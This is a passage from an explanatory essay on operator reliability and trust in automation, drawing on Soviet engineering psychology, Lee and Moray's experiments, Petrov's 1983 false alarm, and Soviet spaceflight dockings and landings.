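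In another version of the method, Lavrov and Barchenko's *An Approach to Probabilistic Assessment of the Quality of Results* (2009) replaced right and wrong with four levels of quality. One of its formulas gives the chance that the checker calls the work first-class, although the paper describes it as the chance of producing first-class work. The formula's result includes poorer work that the checker has misjudged, which raises the figure by about a twentieth for the weakest operator in the paper's example.

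### What the formula assumes

The repeat formula is correct only under the following conditions:

- Every new attempt has the same chance p of being right, whatever went wrong before.
- The checker is equally likely to catch every kind of error, and stays as alert on the fifth attempt as on the first.
- The operator can repeat the task as often as necessary, and a rejected attempt does no damage.

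The usual calculation of the spread in total time also assumes that the durations of the operations do not affect one another.

People often break the condition about new attempts, because someone who has misunderstood a task will probably get it wrong again. Suppose an operator misunderstands 5% of tasks and gets them wrong every time, but makes only occasional slips on the others, so that p still averages 0.9. The attentive checker returns each misunderstood task, but the operator gets it wrong again, and eventually the checker accepts a wrong result. The final result is right about 93.9% of the time instead of the 97.8% the formula predicts, so there are nearly three times as many errors. The same condition causes trouble when the worker is an AI system.

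Gubinsky's method can partly allow for this. Another of its standard patterns permits a single repeat, which has its own probability of success and is not checked. With the same figures as before, the result is right 97% of the time if the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and 93% of the time if the operator is confused and has only a 50% chance on the second attempt. But the analyst has to know how much confusion lowers the chance of success, which can't be calculated from the network.

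Kotik had already explained why the analogy between operators and equipment fails here. Engineers assume that parts work independently, while a person's abilities interact and can make up for one another. Engineers also treat a part as either working or failed, but a person can be in many states in between. He concluded that a calculation needs to be paired with a close study of the operator's actual work.

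### Checking one's own work

Often the operator and the checker are the same person, so Gubinsky's p, a and d all depend on that person. G. S. Nikiforov, a Leningrad psychologist, wrote a 1977 book on self-checking, which he treated as a mechanism of operator reliability. In self-checking, people compare what they have done, or are about to do, with a standard and correct the action if the two differ.

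Self-checking is quick and can catch an error before it reaches the machine. It works well against slips, such as pressing the button next to the right one, because the operator still knows which button was right. It fails when the operator's idea of what is right is wrong. Kotik describes pilots who misread an altimeter that had two hands. Almost all their other instruments had only one, and when the altimeter's hands overlapped, pilots sometimes forgot that there was a second. A pilot who looks again with the same habit will probably make the same mistake, so d is close to zero for this error, even if the pilot is conscientious.

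A self-check is not equivalent to a second person's check, even if both catch the same share of errors on average, because people checking their own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. A second person might not share that misunderstanding, although sharing it is more likely if both had the same instructor. A self-check is more useful if it draws on different information. For example, a pilot is more likely to catch an error by comparing the altimeter with a second instrument than by rereading it.

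People can check their own condition as well as their work. E. A. Derevyanko, whom Kotik cites, found that operators can learn to regulate how they use their energy to keep up their output for a time as they tire. Bodrov, Dikaya and Zhuravlev report that A. A. Oboznov, at the Institute of Psychology, later studied how operators learn to manage their own state while working. This ability is valuable, but it can hide fatigue from a supervisor who looks only at results.

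### Monitoring the operator's body

Fatigue may show in the body even when it does not show in the operator's results. According to Kotik's textbook, as people tire, the alpha rhythm in the brain's electrical activity weakens and the beta rhythm grows. Researchers also used the temporary weakening of the alpha rhythm to measure how long a surprise held someone's attention. An instrument that recorded such changes might give a warning before the operator made a mistake.

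Ivanov-Muromskiy and five co-authors, including colleagues at the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, tried to build systems of this kind. In their 1980 book, they aimed to predict people's actions from personality and current state, and to process the measurements automatically. They studied operators in experiments and at work. The subject was also of interest abroad, where JPRS's *USSR Report Life Sciences Biomedical and Behavioral Sciences* (1982) included a long item on the use of physiological information in man-machine systems.

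To support its case, the Kyiv group wrote that only 8 to 16% of workers had the psychological and physiological characteristics their jobs required. It blamed this mismatch for 80 to 90% of the violations of operating conditions at thermal power stations. But if 84 to 92% of the staff at those stations were unsuitable, unsuitable people would commit about that share of the violations even if suitability made no difference. To show that suitability mattered, the group would have needed to compare violations per person among suitable and unsuitable workers. The standard may also have been too strict, since about nine in ten workers failed it.

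Kostin's doubts about measuring workload from heartbeat or brain waves apply here too. Even a reliable sign of fatigue doesn't directly measure how likely the operator is to choose the wrong valve. Researchers can use such a signal to predict errors only after measuring both in the same people doing the same task.

Gubinsky's successors have nevertheless started to combine the two approaches. In 2021, Lavrov and colleagues proposed using neural networks to estimate the probabilities for each operation from the operator's training, motivation, stress and type of nervous system. Nebylitsyn's traits thus become inputs to Gubinsky's calculation. *Methodology for dialogue management in human-machine systems under the risks*, published by Lavrov, Siryk and colleagues in March 2026, describes a method that recalculates the probabilities at each step as the operator's stress changes. In one version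 for online learning, the program estimates the user's state from their typing rhythm.

### Predictions and performance

Kotik came closest to testing a prediction. He measured how often pilots caught instrument failures with and without the light. These measurements are direct evidence about the two cockpits. But he calculated the overall reliabilities of 0.930 and 0.999 from a formula, and did not compare them with how often the complete system failed in service.

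Less evidence has been published for Gubinsky's networks. In *Assessment of the Reliability of a Human Operator in Access Systems*, Lavrov, Lavrova and Pasko (2020) tested their version in computer experiments, which can show how a model responds when its inputs change, but not whether people make errors at the rate it predicts. The 2026 paper lists uses in chemical production, gas transport and banking, but gives no accuracy figures for them.

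The 2021 paper reports a trial at an agricultural university in Sumy, Ukraine, where an online learning system used the method to choose modules and advise students. The average score rose from 72.32 to 81.43, and the share of students who refused to work with the system fell from 24.8% to 7.3%. These results are encouraging for the teaching system, but they do not test the reliability formula, because students may have done better for many reasons and the paper does not compare predicted error rates with actual ones.

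An operations manager could make that comparison fairly easily. The manager would plant a known number of errors in a routine task, measure how often operators and checkers get each step right, predict the final error rate, and then count the errors that get through. For now, the arithmetic is a sound way to compare two procedures when the inputs are known. The weakest input is d, because few organisations know how many errors their checkers miss.

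## When did operators trust automatic systems too much or too little?

The number of errors a checker misses depends partly on trust, because someone who expects a machine to be right will check its work less closely. *Trust in automation*, a widely used American review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, and it may or may not follow from trust. For example, a pilot who trusts an autopilot may still fly by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

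In the review's terms, people over-trust a system when they trust it more than its abilities justify, and distrust it when they trust it less than they justify. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-trusted their automatic navigation system. After it malfunctioned, they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, even though the controllers could have helped.

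Soviet psychologists knew about both errors but seldom measured trust. In her Moscow dissertation, *The Psychology of Specialists' Trust and Distrust of Technology*, Akimova (2025) says that Russian research on work had in effect ignored trust in equipment. She has reason to stress how new her subject is, but the flight experiments fit her description. Zavalova and her colleagues attributed late takeovers to the pilot's passive role and the loss of readiness that came with it, and did not rely on a trust score.

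Akimova mentions one exception, involving computers. In 1983 researchers described a "coefficient of trust" that rated how far a computer system should trust each user. It was a defence against people who typed false answers, tried to clog the memory or insulted the machine. A year later O. K. Tikhomirov reported that users' own trust in a computer strongly influenced what they did next.

Soviet psychologists also had a theoretical reason not to study trust. Lomov wrote in 1966 that the relation between person and machine is always that of a worker and a tool. On that view, trusting an autopilot is little more than a figure of speech, and psychologists should study the worker's role, knowledge and responsibility. Studying roles has a practical advantage, since a designer can change an operator's role but cannot directly change their trust. But without a measure of trust, it is hard to tell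 whether an operator trusted a system too much or too little.

### Kostin's two errors

In a 2011 article on spaceflight, much of it about pilots, Kostin gave the clearest account of operators trusting automatic systems too much or too little. He traced both errors to the passive role that automation gives the operator.

Distrust, which he considered widespread, also has two causes in the equipment. Automatic systems behave unpredictably in unforeseen situations, and they can fail without setting off an alarm. An operator who knows this cannot assume that the system is working just because no alarm has sounded, and has to look for other signs of trouble, such as unusual behaviour. But a working autopilot also behaves unusually when it is correcting for unusual conditions, such as a strong crosswind. A pilot who notices the aircraft flying a little differently from normal may therefore switch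 off an autopilot that is working properly.

An operator who trusts an automatic system too much may instead try not to notice an unexpected problem, when the right response is to switch the system off and take over. This resembles automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as the tendency to favour a system's output even against contradictory information. Ignoring a problem differs from the late detection in the Soviet flights, where pilots apparently had not seen the deviation at all. A louder alarm may help a pilot who has not seen a problem, but it helps much less if the pilot has seen it and explained it away.

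Kostin added that pilots are not sure that the automatic system can complete the flight, or that they could do its work if it failed, yet they remain responsible for the outcome. He concluded that automation in practice makes pilots less reliable, but he gave no figures.

He listed late takeover among the effects of distrust, although a pilot who distrusts the autopilot should presumably take over early. Self-doubt may explain this, because a pilot who trusts neither the autopilot nor their own flying has no better option and may wait. If so, two pilots can take over equally late, one because they trust the autopilot too much and the other because they lack confidence in their own flying. The first needs to experience more failures in training, while the second needs more practice at flying by hand. A researcher has to ask about both trust and self-confidence to tell them apart.

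### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray studied operators' trust in automatic controllers at the University of Illinois. Their operators ran a simulation of a pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs. The plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could choose between automatic and manual control. The researchers introduced faults and had operators rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments.

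| Experiment | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How faults change trust | The effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials |
| 2 | Whether the ratings match operators' choice of control | Trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers |
| 3 | Whether this holds for other faults | The same kind of model still described operators' choices, and their biases matched their general attitudes to automation |
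| 4 | What operators look at | They monitored controllers they distrusted more often, and certain patterns of monitoring went with poor performance |

Lee used a time-series model, which follows how the ratings and the use of automation change together from trial to trial. A simplified model of this kind is:

automatic use now = h × (previous automatic use) + k × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

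As an invented example, suppose that h is 0.6, k is 4, the bias is 20, and operators rate their trust and self-confidence out of ten. An operator who gives both the same rating will settle at 50% automatic control. If a fault then lowers trust to three points below self-confidence, automatic control falls to 38% on the next trial and 31% on the one after, and eventually settles at 20%. A colleague with the same ratings but a bias of 32 will settle at 50% after the same fault. A supervisor therefore cannot tell how much an operator trusts the automatic system just from how much they use it.

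They also show that habit and bias affect the choice, so a good fit does not mean that trust alone determines it. Operators may adjust their ratings to match what they have been doing. According to Akimova's summary, the two researchers could predict a switch to manual control with up to 80% accuracy, but the share of variation explained is a different measure from the share of correct predictions.

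*Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) cites a later experiment by Lee and Moray for the finding that people often do without automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it. Kostin's hesitant pilot has little self-confidence and little trust in the autopilot, so the difference is near zero, and the pilot's choice depends on habit and bias. If the autopilot is already on, the pilot may well leave it on.

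Another experiment that Akimova describes makes this explanation more plausible. Lewandowsky and colleagues had operators delegate part of a control task to an automatic system or to another operator. Errors by the system sharply reduced operators' trust in it, but they also reduced operators' confidence in themselves, and both recovered only after a long period without errors. A failure that lowers both trust and self-confidence can leave the difference between them almost unchanged. No one seems to have tested this explanation on Kostin's pilots.

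In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) also examined what operators did before severe simulated accidents. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and some kept control by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. Switching on the automatic controller took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort does not explain why they stayed in manual.

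Kostin describes operators who switch off equipment that works. These operators showed a different kind of distrust, because they failed to switch the equipment on when they needed help. This gives some support to Kostin's proposal of mutual redundancy, since a machine that steps in without being asked could have helped them.

Different working conditions can explain why these operators were willing to leave faulty automation while the pilots on the Soviet flights intervened late. The pasteurisation operators chose between manual and automatic control throughout the task, and the faults made automatic control impossible. A pilot on a long, quiet flight has not recently practised making that choice and gets no such clear sign of failure.

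### Is distrust always an error?

Operators pay closer attention to equipment they distrust, which helps if the equipment is unreliable. Muir and Moray, who used a similar task, also found that operators monitored automation less as they trusted it more, and found a strong link between trust and use.

Muir and Moray reported that trust rests first on faith, then on the machine's dependability, and finally on its predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated their procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records the attempt as a failure. The failure mainly undermines the account of how trust develops. The link between trust and use has better support, because Lee found it in two experiments of his own.

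Akimova treats trust and distrust as partly independent, so an operator can have a lot of both. In her account, trust makes work more efficient and distrust makes it less efficient, but either can make it more reliable. This makes sense if the two concern different functions, as when a pilot trusts an autopilot to hold altitude but is wary of how it handles a failed sensor. A single overall trust score would hide that difference, which matters for safety.

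Knowledge helps people make such distinctions. According to Akimova, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found that people trusted an automatic system more, and used it more, when they knew what errors it might make. If people know the cause and limits of an error, they have less reason to doubt the rest of the system. But the explanation could also make them too forgiving, so a trainer would need to check that they relied on the system more where it worked well and less where it did not.

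### Answering for the machine's work

Ponomarenko thought that automation also changed how operators felt about their work, and that people therefore prefer manual control to many automated systems. His 1997 book on the "spirituality" of professionals, cited by Kostin, argues in rather Marxist language that automation alienates workers from the means of production. They become controllers rather than performers, their individuality counts for less, and confusion replaces their professional pride. They also have to answer for things they did not do. Ponomarenko added that a machine can take a pilot into conditions beyond human ability without relieving the pilot of responsibility.

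If he is right, operators who prefer manual control do not necessarily distrust the automation. A pilot may believe that the autopilot flies better and still prefer to fly, because someone who will be blamed either way may want to be blamed for their own actions. Lee and Moray's experiments cannot test this, because the plant was simulated and no operator faced an inquiry.

Kostin's summary gives no survey or count of how many pilots felt as Ponomarenko described, though Ponomarenko knew pilots well. Oleynik, Zvonikov and Korenkova (2023), reporting on a meeting for his ninetieth birthday, credit him with more than 20,000 flight experiments in 18 years, some with real equipment failures. That is about three a day, so the figure probably includes work by his colleagues.

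In air force psychology, Gander and colleagues distinguish the "personal factor", meaning the characteristics of a particular pilot that led to an emergency, from the "human factor", meaning the ways in which the equipment affects how all pilots perform. They attribute 46% of the causes of accidents to the human factor. The distinction helps in assigning blame, because investigators should look at a pilot's training or health when only that pilot misreads an instrument, and at the instrument when many pilots do. They also report that specialists expect to find at least five causes behind an incident, so an inquiry that considers only the pilot is probably incomplete.

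Kostin took the argument about responsibility further by claiming that the designers of automatic equipment take part in control from a distance through it, so an operator who depends on the equipment really depends on them. Akimova's results fit this view. She found that trust in equipment rose and fell with trust in its manufacturers, in colleagues and in oneself as a professional. Trust in the equipment and its makers was also much lower than trust in colleagues and managers.

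Kostin's rule was that responsibility belongs to whoever has the right to decide. In spaceflight, this makes the designers responsible, along with the ground controllers whose permission crews needed. Without this rule, he wrote, automatic modes give designers a convenient way to pass responsibility to someone else.

This is persuasive for cosmonauts, but a formal right to decide is not enough to make someone responsible. An airline pilot may disconnect the autopilot at any moment, so Kostin's rule, taken literally, would make the pilot responsible for a failure that set off no alarm and left two seconds to act. A fairer rule would also require that the person had the information, time and controls to do better. Someone without the right to decide can still have a duty to report what they see, and one night in 1983 an officer had to decide what that duty required.

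### Petrov's alarm

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts an incident in the first hour of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a missile-warning bunker near Moscow. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false. Sunlight reflected from high clouds over North Dakota had triggered it.

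According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov distrusted the warning mainly because he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage of missiles, and five were too few. That expectation did not come from the satellites, so a fault in them could not affect it. He also doubted the satellite technology, which was new, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first, because radar could detect missiles only minutes after the satellites did, but it became stronger as time passed.

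The case also complicates Kostin's rule about responsibility. In an interview quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis said that the protocols required Petrov to report the attack up the chain of command. By calling the warning false, Petrov took on part of a decision that belonged to his superiors.

Petrov's case does not prove that operators should trust their own judgement over the machine's. He is famous because he was right, and an officer who had wrongly dismissed a real warning would be an example of the opposite lesson. His reasons come from interviews he gave afterwards, when he knew how the night had ended. Even then, he said in a 2013 interview cited in the encyclopaedia article *Stanislav Petrov* that he had never been sure the alarm was false.

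Being right about one alarm is also weak evidence of good judgement when real attacks are very rare. Suppose that on a given night the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. About 99% of alarms would then be false, and an officer could be right that often by rejecting every alarm without looking at the screen. Petrov differs from that officer in his reasons. To find out how well such reasons work, researchers would have to see how officers respond to both real and false warnings. They could do this only in exercises, where the officers would probably suspect that no missiles were coming.

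## What did the Soviet space programme show about relying on automation?

The crews of Soviet spacecraft had to judge automatic systems when a mistake could kill them, unlike officers in an exercise, who know that no missiles are coming. Designers, instructors and cosmonauts later wrote about these flights. Their accounts often conflict, and most of them were defending a position, so a single flight is seldom as strong evidence as the writer believed.

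### Vostok's locked controls

Vostok's control panel had 4 switches and 35 indicators, while that of Mercury, the first American crewed spacecraft, had 56 switches and 76 indicators. Gerovitch explains that in an emergency, a Vostok cosmonaut could only turn the spacecraft to the right attitude and fire the retrorocket, the engine that slows it to leave orbit, by hand. American astronauts could also separate from the booster, start the emergency rescue system and release the parachutes.

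Before Gagarin's flight, the designers put a digital lock on the manual attitude controls because nobody knew whether a person would stay sane in orbit. Nine days before the launch, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev raised this question at a meeting of the Party leadership, and the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had to give his personal assurances. The designers debated whether to radio the code to Gagarin in an emergency, but decided to put it on board in a sealed envelope. Before the launch, two people each told him the code, without knowing about the other, so that he would not lose time opening the envelope.

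Vostok was automatic partly because of how its designers got it approved. In 1958 they were competing for support with a reconnaissance satellite, which the military wanted more. Konstantin Feoktistov, who led the group, promised officials that his spacecraft could also fly without a crew and bring back a whole camera. One official asked who would talk over the radio on an automatic satellite. The plan won approval anyway, and the designers finished the automatic controls before starting on the manual ones. Boris Raushenbakh, who ran the department responsible for the controls, thought the cosmonaut needed to be convinced that he could get home even if everything else failed.

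### The designers' case and the cosmonauts' case

The designers had good practical reasons to prefer automation. They could test a spacecraft without risking a crew, and cosmonauts would need less training. Feoktistov told the cosmonauts that, in principle, automatic systems would do all the work, to avoid accidental human errors. He later said that someone who only controls a spacecraft is an "unjustifiable luxury", since the same seat could carry a scientist.

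Raushenbakh and Alexei Eliseev, an engineer who became a cosmonaut, argued that manual control takes constant practice, while automatic control is rarely hard to build. Kostin rejects their second point. He also objects that their plan relied on the crew to recognise a failure and take over in time, which is very difficult for someone who has only been watching.

In his memoirs, *Rockets and People* (2011), Boris Chertok, a leading designer of control systems, writes that the automatic units for descent, landing and emergency rescue never let the designers down in hundreds of launches over 30 years. He attributes the accidents during descent and landing to other systems. But a cosmonaut died in 1967 when his parachute failed, and Chertok describes the parachute as part of the landing system. The perfect record he claims therefore depends on what he counts as part of the automatic unit.

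Automation also changes which errors people make. In *Engineering and Psychological Support for the Professional Activities of Cosmonauts* (2024), Samarin, Anisimov and colleagues at the Russian training centre write that new technology removes a range of crew errors, but that "smarter" ones appear over time.

The cosmonauts argued that a person on board can deal with the unexpected and repair equipment in flight. They wanted designers to plan the crew's work first and the equipment afterwards, as Leontiev and Lomov had recommended. Alexei Leonov's spacewalk from Voskhod 2 in March 1965 is a good example. His suit ballooned until he could not get back into the airlock. The rules required him to report the problem and wait for instructions. Instead he lowered the pressure in his suit without asking and went in headfirst, which was also against procedure. He had practised the spacewalk more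 than 150 times on a simulator, but had not rehearsed this situation.

In 1985 a crew rescued the space station Salyut 7, a task that no automatic system of the time could have done. The station had stopped working, so it could not guide an approaching spacecraft. Vasilyev (2021), in *Historical Aspects of Organizing and Conducting Training of Cosmonauts for Space Flight*, describes how Vladimir Dzhanibekov and Viktor Savinykh reached it in Soyuz T-13 with help from the ground, docked by hand and repaired it.

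Some designers came to agree with the cosmonauts that they should be trusted more. After another failed docking, Vasily Mishin, Korolev's successor, told a state commission that the programme would already have had successful dockings if the cosmonauts had been trusted more. Kostin takes this remark from Ponomareva's writings. It is stronger evidence than similar complaints from cosmonauts because Mishin was criticising his own policy.

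### Voskhod 2 comes home

The day after Leonov's spacewalk, he and his commander, Pavel Belyaev, had to return to Earth without the automatic system. The designers had moved the instrument panel, the optical sight and the hand controller to fit extra seats and equipment into what was basically a Vostok. They thought the crew would hardly ever need manual control.

1. **The automatic system failed.** It did not turn the spacecraft to the right attitude, so the retrorocket did not fire.
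2. **The ground decided on manual control.** After a short and tense discussion, officials told the crew to orient the spacecraft by hand and fire the engine on the next orbit.
3. **Belyaev left his seat.** The sight and controller were to his left, and he could not use them while strapped in. He took off his helmet and lay across both seats, while Leonov held him by the torso to stop him floating in front of the sight.
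4. **They fired late.** By Gerovitch's account, they returned to their seats to balance the spacecraft, which took 30 or 40 seconds, and spent a few more seconds checking its attitude.
5. **They overshot.** They landed in a snowbound forest in the Urals and spent two nights there.

The accounts differ on what happened at the fourth step. Zak, in *Voskhod-2 lands in the wild*, writes that both men were apparently still out of their seats when Belyaev pressed the button, and that this shifted the spacecraft's centre of gravity. He puts the overshoot at more than 800 kilometres. A spacecraft in low orbit travels about 7.8 kilometres a second, so a 45-second delay would explain only about 350 kilometres of the overshoot. The rest must have had another cause, such as the engine firing in a slightly wrong direction. This supports Zak's account.

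The cause of the original failure, which nearly killed the crew, is also disputed. Zak blames the system that oriented the spacecraft by the Sun, and AmericaSpace's *To Swim in Space* (2014) says that gas from the charges that jettisoned the airlock had probably affected its sensor. Gerovitch instead blames an error in the mathematical model, which led the automatic system to treat working attitude engines as faulty and shut them down.

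Either way, manual control saved the crew, but the poor layout of the controls probably put them hundreds of kilometres off course. Designers who think a backup will never be needed are likely to put it wherever there is space.

### Soyuz 1

Vladimir Komarov made the first crewed flight of the next spacecraft, Soyuz, in April 1967. One solar panel snagged on the spacecraft's outer covering and did not open. According to The Space Review, an orientation sensor had fogged up. A separate ion-based orientation system was also unreliable. Komarov brought the spacecraft out of orbit by hand, using a method that he and ground controllers had to invent during the flight. Gagarin, who was in radio contact with him, asked the designers what they would have done without a human on board.

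Then the parachute system failed. Komarov could not override it manually, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. Gerovitch says in *Construction of the Soviet Cosmonaut* that Soviet designers had rejected a proposal for manual release of the backup parachute, while American astronauts asked for the same thing and got it. Manual release might not have saved Komarov, since a backup parachute can fail too. After the accident, the designers added an automatic emergency system to separate the drogue, the small parachute that opens first.

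Chertok reports that two pairs of uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft, flying under the name Kosmos, docked automatically, one in October 1967 and another in April 1968. But Valentina Ponomareva, an engineer and pilot who trained with the first group of women cosmonauts, writes in *The Human Factor in Space Exploration* (1998) that none of the first test dockings succeeded. Chertok's account is easier to believe on this point because he gives the names and dates of the flights. If he is right, Soviet automatic systems had docked spacecraft twice before any Soviet cosmonaut did so by hand.

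### Dockings by hand and by machine

When crewed flights resumed, General Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, demanded as much manual control as possible. He and the designers agreed that the cosmonaut would steer for the last 150 to 200 metres. The table shows how the most disputed dockings of the next decade went.

| Flight | In control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 3, 1968 | Cosmonaut | Georgy Beregovoi misread the target's indicators and failed to approach it |
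| Soyuz 4 and 5, 1969 | Cosmonaut | Vladimir Shatalov docked by hand, after 800 simulated dockings |
| Soyuz 7 and 8, 1969 | Automatic system | It failed about 1,000 metres from the target, and the spacecraft drifted to 3,000 metres apart while the crews waited for permission to steer |
| Soyuz 15, 1974 | Automatic system | It misjudged the distance to the Salyut 3 station and accelerated when it should have braked |
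| Soyuz 25, 1977 | Cosmonauts | They turned away from Salyut 6 at the last moment and used up most of their propellant trying again |

The Soyuz 15 crew watched the automatic system nearly hit the station, then let it try again, which led to another dangerous flyby. They asked to try a third time by hand, but ground control refused because too little propellant was left. The engineers said that the crew should have recognised the fault at once and switched the system off. Their trainers replied that this emergency was not on the list, so nobody had taught the crew to recognise it. Officials reprimanded both men, who never flew again. Gerovitch thinks politics influenced the verdict, since a Soyuz was due to dock with an American Apollo the following year and the Americans were worried about the automatic system.

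The crew were in the same position as the passive operator in the Soviet flight experiments, but on a real mission with much more at stake. They could see the station and had the means to intervene, but their job was to watch. After the flight, the programme gave pilots manual control of the last 200 to 300 metres.

The Soyuz 25 crew took an active role, but they also failed to dock. Close to the station, they mistook the docking port for its underside and turned away. They had approached at a slightly unusual angle that they had never seen in the simulator, and their hours of practice had taught them to recognise the station from only one line of approach. Planners then made automatic docking the normal mode again and allowed manual control only if the automatic system failed.

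Poor controls caused some of these human failures. Beregovoi complained that the slightest touch on the hand controllers set the spacecraft moving, and that the controls on board differed from those in the simulator. Kamanin concluded that if such an experienced test pilot could not dock by hand, the manual system was too complicated. According to Kostin, Soyuz crews in the 1970s and 1980s almost always failed to complete a manual approach after the automatic system failed, which he blames on the incomplete manual controls. But his claim weakens the cosmonauts' case, because it means a person on board these spacecraft was usually a poor backup.

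### How sound equipment can shut itself down

Soyuz T, a new version of Soyuz with a digital computer, first carried a crew in June 1980. Vasilyev trained that crew and listened to the cabin recording afterwards. The computer flew the approach to Salyut 6 but had to ask the crew's permission before each important operation. The designers called this mode semi-automatic, although the crew only approved what the computer proposed. It went wrong as follows:

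1. About 200 metres from the station, the computer asked permission to brake with the small thrusters.
2. The cabin was dark and the keys were unlit, so the flight engineer took a little longer than expected to answer.
3. Meanwhile, the computer kept recalculating how much the speed had to change. The figure passed 1.8 metres a second, the limit for the small thrusters.
4. The computer therefore chose the main engine and turned the spacecraft around to point it the right way.
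5. The turn made the radar lose the station. The monitoring program declared an emergency and switched off the control system.

All the equipment was working. The commander, Yuri Malyshev, had ten minutes before the spacecraft entered the Earth's shadow. He found the station again and docked by hand, without instruments to measure distance or speed. The designers changed the program before the next flight.

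The crew saved the docking, but the problem had started because the computer required a person's approval and nobody had planned for a slow answer. A fully automatic approach would probably have avoided the problem. Asking a person to approve each step adds a delay, which designers have to allow for as they would for any other part of the system.

The success also changed how crews behaved. Vasilyev writes that later crews switched to manual control whenever they thought they saw something wrong, and the chief designer had to plead with them to let the automatic system finish.

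Kostin built a general argument on failures of this kind, though he dates the first to Soyuz T-6 in 1982. Like Golikov, he starts from the unpredictable ways a large spacecraft's systems affect one another. The diagnostic program compares measurements with fixed limits. If an unplanned interaction pushes a measurement past its limit, the program reports a fault that does not exist and switches off a working unit. It then starts the spare, gets the same out-of-limit measurement and switches that off too.

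Spare units, the usual way to make equipment reliable, do not help if the program wrongly rejects every unit it tries. As an invented example, suppose a unit has a 1% chance of breaking down during an approach, and the program has a 0.5% chance of making this error. With one unit, the approach fails about 1.5% of the time. A spare reduces this to about 0.51%, and a second spare to about 0.50%. More spares cannot bring it below 0.5%, because they protect only against breakdowns.

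The argument holds for identical units that depend on one program, but it does not show that only a person can help. On some flights, ground controllers switched the diagnostic program off. A second program that used different measurements might catch the mistake, as a crew member can by looking out of the window.

False alarms also often do less harm than missed faults. A spacecraft that breaks off a good approach can usually try again if it has enough propellant, whereas one that continues a bad approach may hit the station. Soyuz 15 needed a program that aborted the approach sooner. Designers who loosen the limits to prevent false alarms will miss more real faults, so they have to compare the harm from each.

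### Soyuz T-6, Progress and Buran

Kostin's own examples are less clear than Soyuz T-2. On Soyuz T-6, which carried the French cosmonaut Jean-Loup Chrétien, the automatic approach stopped about 900 metres from Salyut 7, and Dzhanibekov docked by hand. Kostin says the automatic system had wrongly diagnosed a fault. ESA's *Premier Vol Habite* calls it a computer failure. Both could be true, since a program can halt a computer that has nothing physically wrong with it, but confirming this would require the flight data.

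In July 2009, Gennady Padalka took remote control of an uncrewed Progress cargo ship from inside the International Space Station. Kostin writes that the automatic system had given no alarm but did not fly around the station to the right port. Other accounts contradict him:

- GPS Daily's *Progress I 67 Docks After Five Day Flight* (2009), which follows the manufacturer, says that the ship did the fly-around automatically.
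- SpaceRef's *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 29 July 2009* (2009) mentions a discrepancy in the ship's range when the fly-around was complete.
- The Register's *Space freighter flipped to manual for ISS dock* (2009) says that Padalka took over about ten minutes before docking, because the radar guidance had not lined the ship up properly.

The ship had therefore probably finished its fly-around before the trouble became clear. The case supports Kostin's view that automatic systems can go wrong without an alarm, but it is not an example of false diagnosis. He considers it significant that this happened on the 67th flight of the series, by which time engineers should have removed every fault. The designers could cite the same record in their favour if most of the other 66 ships docked automatically, but Kostin does not say how many did.

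Kostin has a better example in the Progress spacecraft that the station's crew docked by remote control on 1 May 2010. People blamed its failed approach on the software or on a sensor that measured pressure in the thrusters. Kostin reasons that the thrusters themselves must have been sound, because the crew then used them to dock. He is probably right, although an intermittent fault would look the same.

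Two months later, the manual backup disrupted a good automatic approach. FlightGlobal reports that another Progress was approaching under its autopilot, with the remote-control system on standby. The television transmitter for manual docking interfered with the remote-control system, which failed and triggered a command to cancel the approach. The ship flew safely past and docked automatically at the next attempt. A manual backup adds another system that can interact with the others in unplanned ways, so Kostin's argument about complexity applies to it as well.

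Buran, the Soviet space shuttle, is the designers' best example of successful automation. Four months before its first flight in 1988, Leonov and Igor Volk, who led Buran's cosmonauts, wrote to the Soviet government asking it to cancel the plan to fly without a crew, partly because they did not believe an automatic flight could succeed. They noted that the American Shuttle had carried a crew from its first flight. The government ignored them, and Buran orbited the Earth and landed on its runway with nobody on board.

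Kostin stresses that Buran made an unexpected manoeuvre just before landing, which baffled the ground controllers. He takes it as further proof that such systems are unpredictable. But the manoeuvre did no harm. Kostin also says that pilots tend to switch off a working autopilot when it flies in an unusual way, so a pilot on board Buran might have done the same.

One good landing is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails half the time still has an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The landing is better evidence for testing without a crew, because if the cosmonauts had been right about the automatic system, the designers would have lost a spacecraft but no lives.

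### Experiments on Lake Ladoga

After the failed dockings of the 1970s, Korolev's old design bureau, by then called Energia, paid the Institute of Psychology to study how cosmonauts work. Kostin and Golikov, who both took part in the experiments, describe them in *Studies of the Professional Activity of Cosmonauts* (2014).

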